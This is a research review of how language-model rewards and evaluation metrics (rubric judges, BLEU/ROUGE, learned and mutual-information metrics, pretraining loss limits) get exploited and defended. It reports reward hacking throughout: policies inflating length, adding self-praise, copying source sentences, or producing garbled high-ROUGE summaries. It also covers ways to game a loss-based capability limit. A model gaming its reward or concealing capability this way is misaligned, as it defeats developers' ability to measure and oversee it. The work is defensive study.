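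Their best method also gave more weight to the judge that was more certain of its mark. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as the judges, it scored 0.364, but GPT-4o-mini also marked the benchmark, so this result is not fully independent. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with fixed answers, the best pair of judges reached 41.2%, compared with 40.6% for the best single judge. Excluding disputed responses can't help with an error that both judges make, because they don't disagree about it.

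### Penalties and rubrics that change

A developer who knows a judge's weakness can penalise responses that exploit it. Liu, Harrington and colleagues found that the average response grew from 1,610 to 3,869 characters when GPT-4o-mini was the only judge. With a length penalty, the average was held to 1,815 characters and the HealthBench score was 0.314 instead of 0.296. The test cut off very long responses, which may account for some of the difference in score.

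General penalties are less reliable. Rezaei and colleagues added the same list of general requirements to every human-written rubric. The model's win rate rose from 52.4% to 53.8% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, but fell from 46.4% to 44.4% on AlpacaEval, another test of instruction following.

Many faults become visible only after a policy has started to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in the reward, such as a bonus for self-praise, so they could track the score with and without the bonus. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six of their eight runs and did not appear in the other two. It tended to start sooner when good responses already contained the rewarded feature. Training without a planted bias raised a model's HealthBench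 score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

Revising the rubric during training can catch some of these faults as they appear. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, a model compares eight pairs of responses to each prompt, with one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. The win rate on AlpacaEval was 55.0% with this method and 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics. After a correction for length, the rates were 30.4% and 28.0%, so much of the improvement may come from longer responses.

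They also prove that the error in the average update is at most the total weight of the missing criteria times a factor that depends on the policy. Adding the right criteria lowers this limit, but the proof assumes that the judge marks them correctly. A model that writes criteria can also misjudge the responses it learns from. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which uses a model to compare competing rubrics, acknowledges this problem for complex code and suggests also running the code. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts, which can complement later revisions.

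### A judge that training never uses

Gehrmann recommends that the two fields share methods but that developers not use the same measure as both reward and evaluation. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluate the model's responses to a separate set of prompts. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so using it for every training sample would have been expensive.

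In medicine, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses rose to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. Consistently stricter marking alone can't explain why one score fell while the other rose, because it would lower Claude's scores throughout.

To counter this, the researchers ignored a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. All responses to the same prompt were marked on the same criteria to keep the comparison fair. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, ignoring about half of the criteria raised Claude's score from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between responses led to a score of 27.0% in medicine, which was worse than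 leaving the rubric unchanged.

But the ordinary runs had peaked at 67.5% in science and 31.2% in medicine, so using the model saved at each peak would have worked better than continuing to train with this remedy. Finding the peak requires the separate judge, so the evaluation is more useful here than the change to the reward. Choosing among 30 saved models also optimises against that judge far less than training on its scores would.

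Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no judge and takes less compute. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how likely it is to write those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. This signal avoids a judge's marking errors, but it can't reveal faults that the rubric doesn't cover.

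### If the panel shares the training judge's biases

A separate panel can detect only the errors it doesn't share with the training judge. If the judge and all three panel members mark the same false claim about iron tablets as correct, the new credit counts as real progress. Both scores rise together, and the measured exploitation is zero. A growing gap between the scores is good evidence of a problem, but close agreement is only weak evidence that there is none.

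Models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. The average correlation φ between the models' errors was 0.39. The effective number of independent votes among k judges is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

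which comes to 2.2 for the nine models and can never exceed 2.6, however many similar judges join. A panel of three with the same correlation would have about 1.7 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they all gave the same verdict, it was right only 90.9% of the time. The test deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are debatable, and correlations may differ for medical rubrics.

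Mahmoud and colleagues measured how well their judges agreed with medical and science experts, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on met and unmet criteria. In medicine, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong training judge 80.2 and the weak one 76.3. The science results were similar. These scores support the finding that the weak judge was worse. But the strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the 15–28% of its new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. Another limitation is that the experts marked responses from older GPT-4 models, not from policies trained against a judge.

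Some of the evidence, such as the near-tripling of response length, doesn't depend on the panel. To catch mistakes that all the models share, a developer needs a different kind of check, such as a calculation, a search for the cited source or an expert's opinion. Experts don't have to mark every response, because a sample of 300 independently chosen new credits is enough to estimate the share of wrong ones to within about six percentage points.

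## Metrics that compare a text with a reference text

Before developers had model judges, they usually scored translations and summaries by comparing them with a reference, a text a person had written for the same task. The standard metrics, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and short phrases that the two texts share. BLEU mainly measures how much of the output appears in the reference and lowers the score of short outputs, while ROUGE was designed to measure how much of the reference appears in the output.

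Suppose the reference is "The bridge closed after an engineer found cracks." The output "The bridge closed after an engineer found no cracks" contains all eight words of the reference in order but gets the key fact wrong. "Officials shut the crossing when an inspection revealed damage" is a good paraphrase but shares only "the" and "an" with the reference. Scoring errors like these matter less when an evaluator averages over thousands of ordinary sentences, because better translations tend to share more words with the reference.

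### Word overlap as a reward

Early neural models learned to translate and summarise by predicting the next word of human-written examples. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a second stage of reinforcement learning, with the evaluation metric as the reward. This raised the ROUGE-2 score of their headline-writing model from 13.0 to 16.2 and the BLEU score of their German–English translation model from 17.7 to 20.7. Some of the gain was specific to the metric. Training the headline model on ROUGE lowered its BLEU score from 8.2 to 5.8, while training it on BLEU raised that score to 9.3. All these scores are automatic, so they don't show whether readers would have preferred the new headlines.

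*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used reinforcement learning to train translation models, with a version of BLEU adapted to single sentences as the reward. For English to French, this raised the BLEU score of eight combined models from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. The raters saw only 500 examples, so they could have missed a small improvement. The result still made the researchers doubt that the training had improved anything except BLEU, and they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

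The damage was much easier to see in summarisation. Paulus and colleagues (*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, 2017) trained a model on news articles with ROUGE-L as the reward. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the summary and the reference. Five people then rated each of the summaries produced for 100 articles.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability (1 to 10) | Relevance (1 to 10) |
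|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

One summary from the model trained only on the reward included the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the ordinary model's summary of the same article.

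People liked the summaries from the combined objective best, so ROUGE was still useful as part of a reward. Next-word prediction probably helped by keeping the model close to normal writing, much as a KL penalty does. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that using ROUGE for both training and evaluation amplifies its flaws. In that study, a learned combination of metrics that put less weight on ROUGE-L led to summaries that human raters found more relevant.

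### Learned translation metrics

A learned translation metric is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Using one as the reward can improve translations even when BLEU falls sharply. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used the learned metric BLEURT as the reward. For Japanese to English, the BLEURT score rose from 0.154 to 0.202 while BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8. Human raters, who compared translations from three languages, found that translations left out less of the meaning after training on BLEURT but were not significantly more fluent.

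Some learned metrics need no reference because they compare the translation with the source text. One of these is CometKiwi, which Gehrmann tested on ordinary translations. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of such metrics as rewards. In one example, the task is to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. MetricX, whose scores run from −25 to a perfect 0, scored a Korean translation at −2.36, an English paraphrase at −3.08 and a Chinese translation with an invented final clause at −2.05. In some language pairs, policies trained on such scores learned to copy the source sentence.

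Liu and colleagues added two checks to the reward. If a language detector finds that the translation is in the wrong language, the reward is −25. Otherwise, the reward is the MetricX score plus 20 times a word-alignment score, which falls when the translation omits or adds words. For example, if the source has 10 words and the translation has 15, of which 10 match, then 10/15 of the translated words match and all of the source words are covered. The alignment score is the harmonic mean of 10/15 and 1, which is 0.8. The five extra words therefore lower the reward by 20 × 0.2 = 4 points, far more than the small differences in MetricX above.

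The alignment check gave high scores to words copied from the source, which encouraged translations that mixed two languages, so the researchers added a detector for mixed text. With all the checks in place, they trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaMAX3 model and had Gemini 3 Flash rate its translations against human references. The average rating over more than 1,400 language pairs rose from 57.3 to 67.0. Because Gemini played no part in training, the gain is unlikely to come only from exploiting MetricX, although the added checks address only flaws that someone had already found.

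A second metric is also a weak safeguard if it is closely related to the reward. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on "metric interference", which found that choosing translations by one metric can distort the scores of related metrics and reduce their agreement with human judgements.

### Testing whether a metric resists manipulation

In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that a metric needs both statistical and strategic alignment, which are separate properties. A metric is statistically aligned if its scores correlate with human ratings. It is strategically aligned if a writer can't raise the score without adding relevant information, and loses points for leaving information out.

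They used seven datasets. Three contain peer reviews, one of papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 and two of student homework. Two contain summaries and two contain answers to questions. Four have human ratings of individual texts, which the researchers used to measure correlation.

For the strategic tests, they altered the texts in twelve ways. Six were degradations, which should lower the score:

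- swapping the text for one about a different task
- deleting every other sentence
- deleting every other sentence and having a model fill the gaps
- rewriting the text from limited information, such as a paper's abstract
- compressing it severely
- reversing its verdict

The other six were manipulations, which should not raise the score. They included rephrasing the text, adding empty sentences, and making the claims more positive, more negative, vaguer or more extreme. Some alterations did not suit every dataset, which left 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests. A metric failed a degradation test if its average score did not fall significantly, and failed a manipulation test if its average score rose significantly.

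| Metric | Correlation with human ratings, lowest and highest | Degradation tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.26 to 0.63 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.30 to 0.62 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.32 to 0.57 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.21 to 0.53 | 10 | 26 |
| Mutual information, token by token | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
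| Mutual information, whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Mutual information, statement by statement | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The model judges agreed best with people but were easy to manipulate. BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated negatively with human ratings on one of the homework datasets. The statement-level metric was the hardest to manipulate, although its correlation with human ratings was below GPT-5-mini's on all four datasets. It used Claude Haiku 4.5 for its comparisons, and the same model failed 20 manipulation tests when it acted as an ordinary judge. The metric's resistance to manipulation therefore came from how it used the model.

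Passing the manipulation tests means little unless a metric also passes the degradation tests, because a metric that gave every text the same score would pass all 30 manipulation tests and fail all 37 degradation tests. The whole-text metric is also somewhat insensitive to differences between texts.

Some of the judges' failures are also open to dispute. Xu and colleagues count any significant rise in a rephrased review's score as a failure because the rephrasing adds no information, but the new version may be easier to read, and a human rater might reasonably give it a higher mark. In one degradation test, a model wrote new answers to medical questions without seeing the originals, and GPT-5-mini scored the new answers about one standard deviation higher. Humans rated only the original texts, so it is hard to know how many of the new answers were worse.

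### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. Let X be the candidate text and Y a reference for the same task. The version behind the two most robust metrics is

I(X; Y) = ½ Σ |p(x, y) − p(x)p(y)|,

where p(x, y) is the probability of seeing the two texts together, and p(x)p(y) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The better-known version, due to Shannon, averages the logarithm of p(x, y)/(p(x)p(y)) instead.

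Suppose two reviewers each call half of all proofs sound and half flawed, and they agree 80% of the time. The two ways of agreeing each have probability 0.4, and the two ways of disagreeing each have probability 0.1. If the verdicts were independent, all four combinations would have probability 0.25. Each actual probability differs from that by 0.15, so the mutual information is ½ × 4 × 0.15 = 0.30.

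If the first reviewer replaces half of her verdicts with coin tosses, agreement falls to 65% and mutual information to 0.15. If she calls every proof sound, it falls to zero. Writing "fatally flawed" wherever she would have written "flawed" leaves it at 0.30. These are cases of a general theorem, the data-processing inequality: for any alteration σ that uses no further information about the task or the reference,

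I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Restyling, padding or exaggeration cannot increase the mutual information. A model can increase it by adding correct facts from its own knowledge when it rewrites the text, but those facts are added information.

Mutual information doesn't measure truth. If the first reviewer reverses every verdict, mutual information stays at 0.30, because anyone who knows about the reversal can recover the original verdicts. A usable metric therefore depends on a language model to detect agreement. The whole-text metric in the table uses the model only to check whether two texts describe the same item, and it failed to penalise reversed verdicts in two of the three peer-review datasets. The statement-level metric penalised them in all three.

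### Using an unrelated reference to cancel filler

To compute the statement-level score, a language model splits the reference into separate statements and decides which of them the candidate supports. It does the same with references from other tasks in the dataset, four of them in most of the experiments. The score simplifies to

share of matched statements supported − share of unrelated statements supported.

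Suppose the candidate is a review of one student's proof. The matched reference makes four points: the base case is missing, the induction hypothesis is correct, the last step divides by zero, and the writing is clear. An unrelated reference, about another student's proof, also makes four points, one of which is that the writing is clear.

| What the candidate review says | Matched statements supported | Unrelated statements supported | Score |
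|---|---|---|---|
| The writing is clear | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Base case missing, last step divides by zero | 2/4 | 0/4 | 0.50 |
| Both errors, and the writing is clear | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Both errors, and the hypothesis is correct | 3/4 | 0/4 | 0.75 |

Without the unrelated reference, the generic praise would have raised the second review's score from 0.50 to 0.75. With it, the praise adds nothing, while a specific point still adds 0.25. The praise cancels exactly here because both references contain it. If only 60% of references described the writing as clear, praise that matched would raise the score slightly on average, because it would then carry some information.

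The subtraction also protects against text that causes the model to accept everything, such as the empty responses that answer checkers in mathematics wrongly accepted. If a candidate appears to support every statement in both references, its score is 1 − 1 = 0.

But the formula counts only the reference's statements, so an extra false claim usually doesn't lower the score unless it contradicts one of them. The formula also doesn't penalise length. In summarisation, a policy could output the whole article, which supports almost everything in the matched summary and very little in an unrelated one. By the data-processing inequality, no summary written from the article can have more mutual information with the reference than the article itself. A developer would need a length limit and a separate check for false claims, as with rubrics that mostly reward the presence of certain points.

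### How much a manipulation can gain

Nobody can compute the mutual information between texts exactly, so the metrics estimate it. Suppose that, for the original texts and for every manipulation σ under consideration, the expected score S differs from the true mutual information by at most ε. Then

expected S(σ(X), Y) ≤ I(σ(X); Y) + ε

≤ I(X; Y) + ε

≤ expected S(X, Y) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step uses the data-processing inequality. If ε is 0.03, no manipulation in the set can raise the average score by more than 0.06.

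But ε has to cover every text the writer might produce. Training favours texts that the metric scores too highly, so ε can grow as training continues. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that ε may be large for unfamiliar texts.

The statement-level metric has some further protection because its expected score can never exceed the true mutual information, however bad the language model's decisions are. Manipulating a text can therefore raise its expected score only up to the original text's mutual information, but this may be much higher than the original score. Two detailed reviews of the same paper each nearly identify it, so their mutual information is close to the maximum of 1. If the score is 0.3, a policy could in theory gain almost 0.7 by learning which wordings the model is most likely to accept.

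The token-by-token metric, called GEM, has no such ceiling. Its score is log p(y | x) − log p(y), which is how much the candidate x raises a language model's log-probability for the reference y. If the candidate makes the reference 100,000 times more probable, the score is 11.5. A policy could raise the score with any text that distorts the model's probabilities, and GEM failed seven manipulation tests. In one of them, rephrasing the ICLR reviews raised the GEM score by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with a rise of 0.25 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge.

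All 30 tests used manipulations chosen in advance, and Xu and colleagues did not train a policy against any of the metrics. The result therefore shows resistance to known manipulations, but a policy in training would search for new ones. For future work, Xu and colleagues propose tests with an adversary that searches for changes that raise the score.

### Applying scoring rules to text

A proper scoring rule scores probabilities, so it can't score a paragraph directly. In 2024, Wu and Hartline proposed first turning the text into a set of claims. They worked with peer grading, where students review each other's homework and an instructor's review serves as the truth. A language model lists the points made in the instructor's reviews of an assignment, then decides whether each student review agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The method treats a review that doesn't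 mention a point as predicting the point's usual frequency, then applies a proper scoring rule.

*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which gives 0.5 for saying nothing. Suppose a quarter of all submissions lack the base case.

| The review's claim | Score if it is missing | Score if it is present | Average for a student who hasn't looked |
|---|---|---|---|
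| The base case is missing | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| The base case is present | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Nothing about the base case | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A student who hasn't read the homework gains nothing by guessing. If the score were the share of correct claims, that student could get 75% by always writing that the base case is present. The usual frequency, like the unrelated reference in the statement-level metric, removes credit for what anyone could say without looking.

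The guarantee assumes that a student either knows the answer or knows only the usual frequency. This assumption fitted the reviews in the researchers' dataset, but a language model often has partial beliefs. A student who thinks there is a 30% chance that the base case is missing would average 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.33 = 0.53 by stating that it is missing. That is a higher score than staying silent would earn, even though the claim is probably false. Scoring "probably present" as a probability, such as 0.7, would remove this problem, but the developer would need a reliable way to convert phrases into numbers.

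The rule remains proper even if the language model picks unhelpful points, though it may then measure the wrong things. The guarantee that the rule is proper weakens if the model misreads whether a review agrees with a point.

Many proper rules exist, and some match people's preferences better than others. Lu and colleagues chose the scores for each point to bring the total as close as possible to the instructor's marks while keeping the rule proper. The fitted rule predicted those marks better than Wu and Hartline's rule did. The approach suits a student who reviews someone else's work, because the student can't change whether the base case is missing. A model that reviewed its own work, however, could deliberately make an error and then report it correctly.

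### Peer prediction

Often there is no reference text, such as an instructor's review, and nobody knows the right answer. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores each person's report by how well it predicts what others report. Kong and Schoenebeck later based the score on the mutual information between reports. If the other person reports honestly, the data-processing inequality means that distorting your own report can't raise your expected score.

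The condition that the other reporter is honest becomes important when both reporters are models in training. Two models that review papers could both learn to write only the paper's title. Each report would then predict the other perfectly, which would maximise their mutual information, although neither report contained a judgement. A fixed set of human references prevents this.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, used the idea to train three small models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on mathematics problems without answer keys. The models answer each problem in turn, in an order that changes between rounds of training. The last model sees all the earlier answers, so its response serves as the group's answer. For each earlier response, the method calculates

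r = log p(group's answer | problem, response) − log p(group's answer | problem),

using the probabilities of the model that wrote the response. Each model then trains on its own response, with an update weighted by 1/(1 + e^(r/3)). A response that says nothing about the group's answer has r = 0 and a weight of 0.5. One with r = 3 has a weight of 0.27, and one with r = −3 has a weight of 0.73.

Average accuracy across the three models rose by 3.0 percentage points on simultaneous equations, 2.2 on a set of MATH problems and 4.3 on arithmetic word problems. Feng and colleagues also measured how much accuracy each model would gain if the best of the three chose among its samples. That potential gain shrank by 26% to 40%, so the models had learned to produce more of the answers their peers would have selected.

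Feng and colleagues explain the weights by arguing that a model whose response fits the group's answer should change little, while one that disagrees needs more correction. The formula doesn't quite do this. Training on a response makes the model more likely to repeat it, so the largest weights reinforce the responses that fit the group's answer worst. The improvement may come largely from other parts of the method, since each model also trains on the group's answer whenever that model goes last, and on responses it wrote after seeing its peers' work. Feng and colleagues report that ordinary self-training and training on majority votes did not match their results, but a run with the weights reversed would test their explanation more directly.

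The comparison with standard methods also gives the new method an advantage, because its models trained on the test problems themselves, without the answers, whereas Feng and colleagues trained the supervised learning and GRPO models on 500 problems from another dataset. The experiment doesn't show whether a policy could exploit mutual information as a reward, because r only sets the size of each update and no model was trained to maximise it.

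## Prediction loss as a training objective and as a measure of capability

Most language models first learn to write by pretraining, in which they predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of existing text. The loss is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Developers have probably used more computing power to lower this number than to improve any other metric. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed also using the loss as a limit on how capable AI systems may become.

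### Why the log score suits text

Suppose that in the training text, the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" 60% of the time, "Sydney" 30% and "Melbourne" 10%.

| Model's prediction | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the text | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Exaggerates the commonest word | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.21 |
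| Nearly certain of the right answer | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 2.13 |

The first prediction has the lowest loss, and no other prediction can equal it. If the text has probabilities q and the model predicts p, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by

Σ q log(q/p) ≥ Σ (q − p) = 0.

The inequality holds because log x is never greater than x − 1, and the two sides are equal only when p = q. The log score is therefore strictly proper. The sum on the left is the KL divergence between the text and the model.

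The log score depends only on the probability of the token that occurred. If "Canberra" comes next and the model gave it 0.6, the loss is 0.51 however the model divided the other 0.4. The Brier score also includes the square of every other token's probability. This difference matters little when there are only three possible words, but a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token texts, and a Brier score for the whole text would need the probability of every one. The log score for the whole text is just the sum of the losses on the ten tokens that occurred. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that every proper rule that depends only on the probability of what occurred is equivalent to the log score.

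They avoided the problem by applying the Brier and spherical scores to each token separately. The combined loss is still strictly proper, and if every next-token probability is right, so is the probability of the whole text. They then trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with the log, Brier and spherical scores. On all three datasets, the models trained with the log score learned fastest and gave the best results, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score.

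One explanation they offer is that the log score has larger gradients early in training. When a model gives all 32,000 tokens the same probability, a small increase in the right token's raw score improves the log score at a rate of almost 1, but the Brier score at a rate of about 1/16,000. Strict propriety determines where the optimum is, but not how quickly training reaches it.

The rules also differ in how much they penalise a small error. In one example from Shao and colleagues, the target gives a probability of 0.901 to one label and 0.001 to each of 99 others. A model that gives the first label a probability of 1 has an infinitely bad log score, but its expected Brier score is 0.802, compared with a best possible score of 0.812, and its expected spherical score is 0.9010, compared with 0.9011. Even so, Shao and colleagues report that replacing the log score with the Brier or spherical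 score can improve text generation substantially, including in LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, where they changed only the instruction-tuning stage.

Because the log score is unbounded, a model rewarded with it for stated confidence can increase its reward by deliberately answering wrongly. It can't do this in pretraining, because people have already written the text and the model can't choose what it has to predict.

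### Matching the text, including its mistakes

The last row of the table has the worst loss, although it is the most accurate about geography. The log score favours a model that gives "Sydney" a probability equal to its frequency in the text. Nobody marks answers as true or false in pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues' account of hallucination starts from the same fact. The score doesn't favour usefulness either. If questions on a web forum are often followed by more questions, a good predictor will sometimes continue a question with another one.

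Averaging the loss over tokens can also hide important differences between models. Suppose one token in 10,000 determines whether a proof works, and a better model raises the probability of the right token from 0.1 to 0.9. If its other predictions are unchanged, the average loss falls by only (ln 9)/10,000, or about 0.0002.

Developers often report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. The best prediction in the table has a perplexity of about 2.5, so it is about as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely words. Better prediction also means better compression, because storing a token to which the model assigned probability p takes about −log₂ p bits.

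### The case for a limit based on loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on internal code that OpenAI keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematics problems. If the losses use natural logarithms, these are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1.

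Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. The faster rate may not last if, as a LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026), OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Two general indices of capability don't show the same acceleration. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested this is because models differ in how well they use a longer output, which a test of next-token prediction doesn't measure.

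Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and require proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. They referred to perplexity as a way to measure progress.

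Loss has advantages for this purpose. Most benchmarks have a top score that strong models soon reach. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained informative as many benchmarks became obsolete. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026) calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A limit on computing power is easier to define, but it becomes looser as researchers learn to train better models with the same amount. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. A limit on loss already accounts for such improvements in pretraining.

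### What a limit gives developers a reason to do

A developer who wants the lowest possible loss has to make the model predict as well as it can, but one who must keep the loss above a limit wants the most capable model that still meets that requirement. Strict propriety does not prevent the developer from distorting the model's true predictions to stay above the limit, because it guarantees that every distortion raises the expected loss.

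Suppose the minimum permitted loss is 0.80 and a finished model has a loss of 0.76. The developer adds a meaningless symbol to the vocabulary and gives it a probability of 4% at every step. Each real token then has 96% of its former probability, which raises the loss by −ln 0.96 ≈ 0.041, to about 0.801. When using the model, the developer restores its original predictions by deleting the symbol and rescaling the other probabilities.

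An auditor would easily spot that trick. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an equally obvious one in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but they expect subtler versions. In their example, a model never writes the letter Z and so has infinite perplexity. More subtly, a developer could change how the model splits text into tokens. If a passage has 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, the total loss is 225. Splitting the passage into 200 longer tokens with the same total loss raises the average to 1.125, although the model predicts the passage as well as before. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this case. In other cases, such as a switch to a training objective other than next-token prediction, it may be unclear whether the change counts as gaming.

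A low loss on text the model has never seen is therefore strong evidence that it predicts well. A high loss is only weak evidence that it predicts badly, but a limit has to rely on that evidence to show that a model falls below it. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and also train the model further to bring out any ability the developer has hidden.

### Kaplan's objections

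Kaplan accepts that loss is useful for tracking progress but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit: loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The figures below, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) takes from Kaplan's reply, illustrate the first drawback. The capability score is Anthropic's own index.

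| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Only the trends can be compared between Claude and OpenAI's models, not the losses themselves, because each company tests on its own code and one company's code may be more repetitive.

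Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit, using reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models whose base versions had the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

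That shift is Kaplan's third objection, and he considers it potentially more dangerous than continued pretraining. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate a fixed body of text, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns reward, even when the reward rule is wrong. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, says that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

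Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the progress made outside pretraining. He also noted that the lowest achievable loss is unknown. In the example about Australia's capital, no model can achieve a loss below 0.90, because the text varies. Nobody knows that minimum for a company's code, so it is hard to tell how much room for improvement a given limit leaves.

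Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be better than none. They expect auditors to notice blatant gaming and developers to amend the standard as problems appear, and they think a third party could fairly easily build one test set for all companies. They think gains from reinforcement learning make the limit incomplete rather than harmful. But they also think later training of existing pretrained models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems without breaking the limit.

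Their other main worry is that researchers would keep discovering better pretraining methods while the limit was in force. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit was lifted, so they would restrict that research too. Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit on loss alone, but much weaker against one that also covers the finished model and has an outside auditor. Neither OpenAI essay names such an auditor.

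### Rewards from a sealed test set

Loss can also serve as a reward for making progress. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit* (June 2026) proposes paying a model for improvement on a test set that it can't see. If L₀ is the loss at the start and L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the losses after each of three rounds, the rewards add up to

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + (L₂ − L₃) = L₀ − L₃.

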